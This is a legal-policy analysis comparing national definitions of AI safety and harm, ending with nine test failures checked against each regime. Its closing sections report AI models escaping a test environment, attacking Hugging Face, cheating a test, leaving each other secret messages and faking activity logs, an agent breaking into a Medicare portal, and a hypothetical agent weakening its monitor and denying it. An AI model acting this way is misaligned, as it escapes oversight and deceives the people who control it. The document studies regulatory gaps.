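In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacks the necessary energy and data centres and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

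John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed books risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but nobody has forbidden it to train. Copyright is also a poor substitute for a safety rule, because a model trained entirely on licensed chemistry textbooks could help someone make a nerve agent just as much as one trained on unlicensed copies.

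The government hasn't ruled out legislation. In a letter to the committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### Safety, security and robustness

In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, with five principles for existing regulators to apply. Under the principle of "safety, security and robustness", AI systems should "function in a robust, secure and safe way throughout the AI life cycle", and the people responsible should keep identifying, assessing and managing the risks. The other four principles concerned transparency, fairness, accountability, and ways to challenge a decision.

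The principle uses the word "safe" to explain safety, so a company can't use it to work out how much risk is too much. The government deliberately left that decision to regulators. The medicines regulator would decide how accurate a diagnostic program must be, and the aviation regulator would do the same for an autopilot. The white paper described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, rather than defining it.

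The principles never became binding. The government suggested it might later require regulators to have "due regard" to them, but Parliament never enacted this duty. The white paper is now mostly of historical interest, although Britain still divides AI regulation among its regulators in much the same way.

Those regulators and the courts apply laws that are mostly older than modern AI. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if its safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". Safety here covers risks to property as well as to people. It is unclear whether the Act covers software supplied without a physical product, so it applies more clearly to a faulty robot than to a chatbot. The Equality Act 2010, like Colorado's 2024 definition, covers unintended discrimination that an employer can't justify.

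The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the result of the UK's approach "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some harm from AI, but no single body coordinates them. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, also objects that developers can pass liability to the companies that use their systems, which often have less money and are less able to spot the risk.

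### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. According to Rough, the government then understood AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, "whether accidental or deliberate". This definition was broad enough to include biased models as well as dangerous ones, and the institute's early programme covered effects on society, misuse and autonomous systems.

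On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle also said that the institute's work wouldn't change. That is hard to reconcile with leaving out bias, unless bias had been a very small part of the work. The new remit covers a model that helps someone commit fraud, but leaves a model that marks down female job applicants to others.

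The word "security" in the institute's name suggests deliberate attacks, but the institute also works on safety by studying dangers that nobody intends. In November 2026 it warned Burnham that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He read the passage to MPs, and the committee's chair published the transcript (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

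No statute gives the institute a definition to apply. Suppose its scientists find that a new model can guide an amateur through the hardest steps of making a virus. In California, a large developer would have to treat that finding as a possible catastrophic risk, and in the EU it would be evidence of a systemic risk. In Britain, the institute can tell the developer and warn ministers, but the finding doesn't put the model in any legal category or require the company to act.

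The institute can't require developers to give it access to their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that the institute isn't a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release. In October 2026, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, described weeks of work with the laboratories and the US government to retain that access. He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

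### The careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a much more definite standard for vehicles that drive themselves without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene. To qualify, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

"Acceptably safe" is no clearer than the engineers' phrase "tolerable risk". Section 2 therefore requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles and to frame it with two aims:

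- authorised vehicles will reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers"
- road safety in Great Britain will be better than it would be without these vehicles

British judges and juries have spent decades comparing defendants' driving with that of a "competent and careful driver". Driving that falls below this standard is careless, and driving that falls far below it is dangerous. By contrast, no court has much experience of deciding what counts as a "material" risk from a language model.

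The standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading messages. Suppose there are five deaths per billion miles among all drivers but three among careful ones. A self-driving fleet with four deaths per billion miles would be safer than the average driver but would not meet the first aim. A fleet with three would meet it, but might fail the second if its cheap taxis drew passengers away from buses and put more cars on the road.

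Proving that a fleet meets the standard is difficult because fatal accidents are rare. Great Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below five per billion, the fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ (5 × 10^-9) = 600 million miles without a death, and more to show that it matches careful drivers. Regulators will have to rely heavily on simulations, minor collisions and near misses.

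The Act also leaves some doubt about whether to compare a car with human drivers on its overall record or on individual collisions. A car might have very few accidents overall but occasionally drive into a parked lorry in daylight, which no careful human would do. The phrase "level of safety" suggests that the overall record matters most, but a court trying a human for careless driving would look at the one collision.

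AI laws rarely use a human benchmark of this kind. The EU's product-safety approach requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and the American frontier laws use casualty counts. A human benchmark works for driving because millions of people drive, society broadly agrees on what good driving is, and the police record crashes. Reading medical scans comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. But no human has ever held private conversations with 50 million people at once, so nobody knows what failure rate to expect from a careful and competent person doing so. A human benchmark is wrong for weapons, because a model that explains nerve agents no better than a competent chemist is still dangerous.

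The standard is enacted but doesn't yet apply to ordinary sales. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

### Physical or psychological harm online

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates social networks, search engines and similar services. Section 234 defines harm as "physical or psychological harm", including cases where content leads people to hurt themselves or someone else. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to starve himself can therefore cause harm under this definition. The definition covers lost savings, a damaged building or a refused job only if they also injure someone's body or mind.

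But the Act doesn't require companies to prevent everything that meets this definition. Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act* that services must protect all users from illegal content, and under-18s from certain legal material as well, such as encouragement of self-harm or eating disorders. For adults, the main test is whether the content is criminal. A pensioner who loses her savings to online fraud still gets some protection, because fraud is a priority offence that services must act against.

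The children's duties cover kinds of content that the Act doesn't list only if the content presents a material risk of "significant harm to an appreciable number of children" in the UK. Serious harm to one child isn't enough, though the Act gives no figure for "appreciable".

#### Which chatbots the Act covers

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for search engines and platforms where people post things. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a chatbot falls under the Act only if it resembles one of these services or produces pornography.

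| Service | Covered in December 2026? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that searches many websites to answer | Yes | It counts as a search service |
| A site where users share chatbots or their output with each other | Yes | It counts as a user-to-user service |
| A chatbot that generates pornography | Yes, for age checks | Separate rules on pornography apply |
| A chatbot that answers only from its own model and has no sharing function | No | It fits none of these categories |

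A suicidal man could therefore have the same conversation with two chatbots built on the same model, and the Act would apply only to the one that searches the web. That chatbot's maker could leave the Act's scope by switching off search. When Ofcom, the online safety regulator, investigated the social network X over Grok's sexualised images, this gap kept it from investigating the standalone Grok service in the same way.

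In March 2026, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) acknowledged this "uneven application" in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* and proposed a power to correct it. Parliament granted the power in section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Ministers can now make regulations to reduce the risk of harm from "illegal AI-generated content" and from the use of AI services to commit priority offences (quoted in Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*).

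*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) announces a consultation that runs from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027. Regulations are due to follow later in 2027. Besides chatbots, the consultation covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf.

The new power covers only illegal material. A companion chatbot that flatters a lonely man and gradually talks him out of seeing his friends may cause psychological harm, but its messages are probably not illegal, so the regulations wouldn't cover them. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gives ministers a wider power to restrict children's access to online services or to particular features. The consultation on using this power included age and time limits for chatbots.

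#### Sexual images made with AI

English law now restricts the private use of fake sexual images more than EU and American rules do. According to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*, section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of another adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence has applied since early 2026. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague therefore commits a crime in England and Wales even if he never shares it. Making such an image of a child was already illegal.

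The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer an image generator for child sexual abuse material or for fake intimate images. Both individuals and companies can commit these offences. Before the Act, the law already banned child sexual abuse images, but not models fine-tuned to produce them.

It is less clear whether these offences cover a general image generator with weak filters. According to Osborne Clarke, the child abuse offence concerns a thing "made or adapted" for creating the images, which a general generator isn't. The firm describes the other offence as covering a program or service used to create the relevant images, which might reach further, but legislators mainly had "nudification" apps in mind. The EU's test of reasonable and adequate safeguards addresses general generators more directly.

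### Whether regulators can define safety on their own

The best argument for Britain's approach is that the same model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. An invented fact that would be a nuisance in a pub quiz may be fatal on a hospital ward. A regulator that knows hospitals can set a sensible standard for them and revise its guidance without waiting for Parliament.

Supporters also worry that stricter law would reduce Britain's access to models, nearly all of which come from the United States and China. The opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Elle Smith, 2026) cites research that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The difference is some evidence against copying the EU, but it is only four percentage points, and the UK's 7% arose without a general AI statute.

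Regulators can be slow too. The lawyer Graham Smith (2026) argues in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that the Act was always likely to take years to implement, because Ofcom had to write and consult on dozens of statutory documents. Woodhouse expects full implementation by mid-2027, almost four years after the Act became law.

The more serious problem is that frontier risks don't belong to a sector. The laws for cars, medical devices and social networks don't cover a model that escapes from a test environment. If OpenAI's models had escaped from a laboratory in London and broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have looked to the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Its main offence requires a person who intends to gain unauthorised access, and apparently nobody at the company intended that. Other laws on cybersecurity or data protection might have required somebody to report the break-in,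 but no British law treats a model's escape as an incident in itself.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British law, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. Others include the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to halt deployment. The order makes sense, since an authority can't sensibly require reports of "incidents" or stop "unsafe" models until somebody has defined those words. Among other measures, the committee suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Parliament could borrow the Online Safety Act's definition, "physical or psychological harm", but it would not cover the destruction of a power station or a model that escapes without hurting anyone.

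California's definition is detailed but still appears to exclude a human-directed attack on 40 hospitals. A defender of the UK's current approach could therefore argue that a bad definition may be worse than none. However, California's developers have to publish how they assess the risks its definition covers.

Ministers have started to look for a middle course. In October 2026 they tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. Narayan said the government was considering how the bill could address loss of control, including by having companies identify and report near misses, which the American frontier laws mostly ignore. Elle Smith interprets the amendment as covering a foreign developer when, for example, an energy company uses its model and the developer becomes a critical supplier. On that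 reading, the rules might not cover a dangerous model that no essential service used. The details would depend on later regulations and consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

On 30 November 2026 Burnham offered MPs four new principles: control at every level, transparency about risks, independent verification, and "AI for good". He called them the start of a conversation. Like the 2023 principles, they bind nobody, and a company couldn't breach the principle on control until a law defined what losing control means.

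## South Korea, Japan, Canada and the Council of Europe

Unlike Britain, South Korea has a general AI statute. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, and is one of the few AI laws to define "AI safety". Japan also has an AI statute, but it requires very little of companies. Canada nearly passed a law that carefully defined harm and bias, and the Council of Europe has written a treaty about AI's effects on rights and democracy.

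### South Korea's definition of AI safety

The Korean Act defines "AI safety" in Article 12, which provides for an AI Safety Institute, although most of its definitions are in Article 2. The term means a condition that protects people's lives, bodies, property and the like from risks connected with AI, and that maintains the basis for trust in a society that uses AI.

The first half of the Korean definition resembles the list of harms in ISO/IEC Guide 51, but it leaves out the environment and ends with the open-ended phrase "and the like". Guide 51 accepts that some risk is tolerable, whereas the Korean definition doesn't specify how much protection is enough.

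The second half is more unusual, because people's trust in a program doesn't always match how well they are protected from harm. A diagnostic program might make half as many fatal errors as doctors do, yet patients might refuse to use it after one widely reported death. Under Article 12, this loss of trust seems to be a safety problem, even though the program is no more dangerous than before. A dangerous program that everybody trusts is also unsafe, since the definition requires both protection and trust.

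*Definition and Scope of AI Safety*, by Yoo and the institute's Noh and Cho, distinguishes a narrow sense of the phrase from a broad one. In the narrow sense, AI safety is the technical work of building systems that are robust, explainable and free of bias. In the broad sense, it also includes preparing for misuse and for the physical, economic and social damage that follows a release. Article 12 is closer to the broad sense.

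Korean has separate words for safety (*anjeon*) and national security (*anbo*), so it avoids the ambiguity of the Chinese *anquan*. The Act excludes defence and national security. Kim (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that a government committee decided in November 2026 to pursue a separate law for them. Safety and national security still overlap in practice, as "National security risk response" is one of the tasks in the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy*.

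The definition in Article 12 sets the institute's work but places no duty on companies. Article 32 does, under a heading that KLRI (2026), the research institute that translates Korean statutes, renders as "Obligation to ensure AI safety". The Korean text of Article 32 refers to the safety of an AI system as *anjeonseong*, a slightly different word from the term defined in Article 12, though an English reader would assume they were the same. A court could still look to Article 12 for guidance, but a company probably doesn't breach Article 32 just by damaging public trust.

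### High-impact and high-performance AI

The Act's main safety duties apply to two classes of system. The first is "high-impact AI". In CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation of the Act's opening articles, this means a system that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and that someone uses in one of eleven areas:

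- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- decisions with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loans
- transport
- government decisions that affect the public, such as whether someone qualifies for a service
- the assessment of schoolchildren
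- other areas that the government adds by decree

A system has to meet both conditions. A program that orders food for a hospital canteen might count as part of health care, but it hardly affects anyone's life or rights. The last item lets the government add new areas without going back to the legislature.

Translations of South Korea's AI Framework Act differ on whether one phrase uses "or" or "and". CSET writes "life, safety, *or* fundamental rights", while the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* has "human life, physical safety, *and* basic rights". Read literally, the second version would exclude a loan-scoring program, which threatens nobody's life. Loans are on the Act's list of covered uses, so an effect on any one of the three must be enough.

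The duties fall on "AI business operators", which *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes as developers that provide AI and businesses that offer products or services using it. For high-impact AI, operators need plans for managing risk, explaining the system and protecting users. They also need human oversight and documents showing that they have taken all these measures. Under Article 33, a company that isn't sure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry.

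Article 32 covers the second class, "high-performance AI". A decree sets the threshold at 10^26 training operations, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. But *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes the class as tied only "in part" to computation. The decree's criteria also include whether the technology is state of the art and how seriously its risks could affect people, so passing 10^26 may not be enough for a model to qualify.

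*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in places that don't host a frontier developer. Its analysis shows two ways in which Korea's definitions differ from the EU and American rules. They don't require a system to perform a variety of tasks, so they could cover a specialised system for designing viruses if its training used enough computation. They also describe systems rather than models, so duties can fall on a company that builds a product on somebody else's model as well as on the model's developer.

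South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of high-performance AI to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to be able to monitor and respond to "safety accidents". It doesn't define an accident or list the risks. A developer would struggle to justify leaving biological weapons out of its assessment, but the Act gives no definition of "loss of control", whereas the EU's Code of Practice does.

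Korean officials called these safety obligations a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). They were first only among countries, because the EU's and California's rules for the most advanced models already applied.

| | AI safety | High-impact AI | High-performance AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Article 12 | Article 2 | Article 32 and the decree |
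| What it protects | Life, body, property and the like; trust | Life, physical safety, basic rights | Mainly life, physical safety and basic rights, through the decree |
| What brings a system in | Any risk connected with AI | Use in a listed area and a significant effect | At least 10^26 operations, with further conditions |
| Who has to act | The AI Safety Institute | Companies that offer the system | Companies that offer the system |

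### What falls between the Korean definitions

The definition of AI safety is the broadest of the three, so a failure can count as a safety problem for the institute even if no one has a duty to prevent it. For example, if a companion chatbot running on a small model encourages a teenager to kill himself, Article 12 covers the danger to his life. But companionship isn't one of the areas for high-impact AI, and the model is far too small for Article 32 to apply. Unless the government adds companion chatbots to those areas by decree, the operator mainly has to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

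The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* discusses two scandals that shaped the Korean debate, an abusive chatbot in 2021 and a wave of sexual deepfakes in 2024. Neither fits the Act's list of high-impact areas. The Act's transparency rules require labels on generated images, but a label does little for a woman shown in a sexual deepfake, who has to rely on criminal law.

The definition of high-impact AI also omits property, which Article 12 mentions. If an AI agent deletes all of a retailer's customer records, the loss is within Article 12 but outside that definition.

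Hiring is on the list, but the definition of an operator may leave some hiring programs uncovered. If a warehouse company buys a recruitment program, the seller is the operator and has the duties. If the company writes the program itself and uses it only on its own applicants, it arguably provides neither AI nor a service that uses AI, so nobody has the duties, even though the applicants are equally exposed. At an event in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticised the Act for leaving it unclear who must manage which AI, and for not having enough procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI that acts by itself causes an accident (Kim, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

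In South Korea, the operator of a high-performance system must have a way to respond if a model escapes from a test environment. The operator may not have to report the escape as an incident, because Schwab and colleagues found Korean duties to report serious incidents only in rules for particular sectors.

Legislators have noticed several of these gaps. They introduced nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (Ahn, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the Act has general rules on high-impact AI but no adequate safety regime for high-risk models. That argument seems to understate Article 32 a little. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. A third would add decisions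 about workers' duties and management to the high-impact list, where employment now appears only in general terms.

Others think the definitions are already too wide. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy—and One Weak Link Could Break It* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, asks the legislature to narrow "AI system" to systems that create new governance problems. It also objects to "blunt regulatory triggers". Narrowing the term would have limited effect, because the main duties also depend on a list of sectors. The Act's definition of an AI system covers the companion chatbot, but the chatbot's operator still escapes those duties because of the list.

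### Japan's law without duties

Japan's AI promotion act (2025) is a much shorter law about research, planning and the use of AI. Article 2 defines "AI-related technology" as technology that replaces human cognition, reasoning and judgement, together with the information systems that use it. The act does not define safety, harm or a high-risk system.

Article 3, which sets out the law's basic principles, states that improper AI research or use could encourage crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to people's rights or the peace of their daily lives. These examples are closer to everyday misuse than to catastrophe. The article therefore requires the *state* to take measures, such as ensuring transparency. The government can also investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and advise the companies involved.

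Japan's law requires businesses to cooperate with the government's measures, but it has no chapter on penalties. If a Japanese developer found that its model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the law would not require the developer to tell anyone. Schwab and colleagues found Japanese material on all four subjects they studied, from risk assessment to incident reports, but none of it was in binding law. Much of the practical advice comes from voluntary government guidelines issued in April 2024, which cover safety, fairness and other topics.

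The argument for this design is that a government can learn from incidents before it sets thresholds, and that companies may share more if they can't be fined for what they disclose. This works only while companies want to cooperate, and a developer with something embarrassing to hide has the least reason to do so.

Taiwan's AI Basic Act (2026) also addresses its principles to the government, but it names safety as one of them. Article 4 combines safety with information security and calls for protection against threats and attacks so that systems are robust and safe. The emphasis is therefore on attacks against the AI. A hiring program that works as designed and rejects women would come under other principles, if at all.

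### Canada's harm and biased output

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. The bill never passed, so its definitions bind nobody, but they are among the clearest that any government has proposed. "Harm" had three parts:

- physical or psychological harm to an individual
- damage to an individual's property
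- economic loss to an individual

The definition had no minimum number of victims, and unlike Britain's Online Safety Act it covered lost money. A pensioner who lost her savings to an AI-assisted fraud would have suffered harm under the third part. Every part required harm to an individual, so the definition excluded a company's loss of its customer records. It covered pollution and damage to an election only if they left a particular person worse off.

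Discrimination was defined separately, under the term "biased output". This meant content, or a decision, recommendation or prediction, that treated someone adversely "directly or indirectly and without justification" on a ground in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as sex, race or disability. The word "indirectly" covers the warehouse program that marks down gaps in a work history, even though nobody intended to exclude women. The definition also covered combinations of grounds, such as when a lender's program treats women as a whole and Black applicants as a whole fairly but marks down Black women. Efforts to reduce a group's disadvantage didn't count as bias.

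The Canadian bill required a company to assess and reduce the risk of harm *or* biased output, so the rejected applicant didn't need to show an injury or a loss. Separating the two terms avoids a problem in the EU's definition of risk, under which discrimination has to count as a harm with some measurable severity.

But these duties applied only to a "high-impact system", and the bill left the criteria to later regulations, so legislators were debating definitions of harm without knowing which systems they would apply to. In late 2023 the minister responsible proposed a list of classes of high-impact system, including hiring and health care, and separate rules for general-purpose systems. By then many critics thought the government should withdraw this part of the bill and consult properly.

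Bill C-27 was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and Parliament was prorogued, which ends every bill that hasn't passed. The immediate reason the bill failed was therefore procedural, although a less disputed bill might have become law in the previous two and a half years. In July 2026, the only Canadian definition in Schwab and colleagues' data was a definition of generative AI from a non-binding document.

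### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to Schwab and colleagues. It opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. South Korea and China took no part in the negotiations.

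The convention binds only the signatories that ratify it. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

The convention does not define safety or harm. It aims to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 requires governments to ensure that risks to these three interests are assessed and reduced, taking account of how severe and probable the effects are. This resembles product safety law but protects very different interests, so the convention covers a burst boiler only as a threat to someone's right to life or property. Most of the other definitions miss a campaign that floods an election with false stories, but the convention easily covers one because it specifically protects democratic processes and people's ability to form their own opinions.

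The Council of Europe's convention places duties on governments, which must apply it to public bodies and to companies acting on those bodies' behalf. For other private companies, each government chooses whether to apply the convention's principles or address the risks in some other suitable way. The convention doesn't require states to cover national security work, and it mostly excludes research on unreleased systems.

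The Council of Europe's convention adds little for frontier models. Schwab and colleagues searched its text for loss of control and for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and found neither. A government could address help with these weapons under the right to life, which states must protect as well as respect. It is less clear which right a model would violate if it escaped from its developer without hurting anyone.

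## Nine failures tested against the definitions

Applying the definitions to the same events makes it easier to compare them. The nine failures below range from a rude reply to help with a biological weapon:

1. A chatbot calls an adult user an idiot.
2. A general chatbot tells a man that he can safely combine two medicines. He does so and spends a week in hospital.
3. An employer buys a hiring program, which marks down a woman for a gap in her work history. Nobody meant to exclude women.
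4. A companion chatbot encourages a 15-year-old to cut himself, and he does.
5. A man uses an image generator with weak filters to make a fake nude of a colleague, then posts it online.
6. A company's AI agent breaks into a public health data portal. It takes no personal records and hurts nobody.
7. Thieves copy the weights of a frontier model, with no injury to anyone.
8. A chatbot gives an amateur expert help with making a dangerous virus. The police arrest him before he releases it.
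9. An agent weakens the software its developer uses to monitor it, then denies having done so.

To keep the comparison fair, every system is assumed to run on a frontier model whose large developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The table treats enacted laws as if they already applied, although the EU's high-risk rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It leaves out ordinary criminal law and, except in Britain, ordinary liability and employment law. Britain has no general AI law, so its column includes older statutes on product safety and equality.

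"Covered" means the event, or the danger it reveals, falls within a definition used in a rule that requires or forbids something. It doesn't always mean anyone must report the event. "Arguable" means the wording is unclear or the answer depends on a detail, such as how the company advertised its product.

| Failure | EU rules on AI systems | EU rules on advanced models | Frontier laws (California, New York, Illinois) | US laws on particular harms | China | UK | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
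|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Insulting reply | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2. False medical advice | Arguable | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Arguable | Arguable |
| 3. Biased job rejection | Covered | Arguable | Not covered | Arguable | Arguable | Covered | Covered |
| 4. Encouraging self-harm | Arguable | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Arguable | Arguable |
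| 5. Sexual deepfake | Covered | Arguable | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Arguable |
| 6. Agent in a health portal | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered | Arguable |
| 7. Theft of weights | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Arguable |
| 8. Help with a biological weapon | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
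| 9. Weakened monitoring | Not covered | Covered | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable |

Every column leaves out at least one of the nine failures, and no failure is covered in all the columns. Many of South Korea's cells are arguable because Article 32 requires companies to respond to "safety accidents" without defining what counts as one. Japan isn't in the table because its AI law gives companies no specific safety duties.

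### Failures that hurt one person

Only China's rules might cover the insult, through the ban on verbal abuse by AI companions or the protection of mental health in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. Being called an idiot once probably isn't serious enough to count, but Article 4 sets no minimum severity that would exclude it.

The EU's two sets of rules treat the medical advice differently. A week in hospital is serious harm to health under Article 3(49)(a) of the EU AI Act. But Article 73 requires reports only from providers of high-risk systems, and a general chatbot usually isn't high-risk. If the company advertised the chatbot for diagnosing illness, the chatbot would probably be a medical device. The company would then have to manage the risk under the AI Act, but it would report the injury under medical device law.

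The developer of the underlying model has a separate duty. Article 55(1)(c), which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes, requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office. That wording doesn't limit the duty to disasters, and the legislators used the same term, "serious incident", in both articles. The man's injury is therefore reportable under this article because of the capabilities of the model behind the chatbot. It wouldn't be if a much smaller model had given the same advice. A developer could object that rules on systemic risk shouldn't cover one patient's mistake about his pills, and the legislators may well have thought so too.

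The biased rejection came from a hiring program, which the EU lists as high-risk, so the provider must look for bias and reduce it. Whether the provider must also report this one rejection depends on limb (c) of Article 3(49), which the European Commission reads as covering only large-scale infringements. In the United States, Colorado's new law will cover the rejection from 2027, whether or not it was fair, but Texas's law doesn't, because nobody intended to discriminate. In China, coverage depends on whether a company that sells software to employers offers it "to the public".

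New York's ban on unsafe companion features for minors covers the self-harm case directly. The EU has to rely on Article 5(1)(b), which applies only if the system exploits a vulnerability such as age. The boy's lawyer would point out that teenagers are easier to influence. The company might reply that its chatbot talks to adults in the same way, so it didn't exploit his age. In Britain, the Online Safety Act applies if the chatbot searches the web or lets users share what it writes, though neither feature has much to do with the danger.

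The frontier laws seem not to apply here, though they leave a little doubt because they don't define "loss of control". Loss of control of a frontier model is reportable if it causes even one bodily injury, and the boy was injured. His family could argue that a model that breaks its developer's rules on self-harm is out of the developer's control. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would make nearly every bad answer a loss of control.

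Most of the regimes classify the deepfake the same way, but the EU's ban applies to the company behind the image generator, while the American TAKE IT DOWN Act applies mainly to the man who posted the picture.

### An agent that breaks in and hurts nobody

The portal case is based on a real event in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later told the Australian authorities that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

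OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, by emailing an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. There is no public sign that OpenAI reported the break-in under any country's law. Australia's government hopes to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

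The American frontier laws wouldn't have required a report either. The agent injured nobody, caused far less than $1 billion in damage and, as far as anyone has reported, didn't deceive OpenAI.

California has applied its definition to a more serious case, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. On 10 August an official from the governor's emergency office told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote S.B. 53, believes his earlier bill, S.B. 1047, would have covered it.

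The official's answer isn't as obvious as it sounds. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compare the attack with the four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm that didn't happen. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and they go through its conditions one by one:

- **Deception.** The models tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote, in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it.
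- **Not in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.** OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in a closed environment. It apparently didn't plan for an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the attack did little financial damage and was a long way from killing anyone.

The first condition now looks much easier to meet. Mission Local reports that an outside investigation, published in late August after the official had given his answer, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The third condition remains doubtful. A state lawyer could argue that escaping from a laboratory and attacking a company without instructions is strong evidence that a model could do something worse. OpenAI could reply that nearly every improvement in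 a model's abilities would then qualify.

The EU's rules on advanced models come closer to covering the Medicare break-in. None of the four parts of Article 3(49) fits it well, but the Code of Practice also calls on signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models. Coverage would then depend on whether this breach was "serious".

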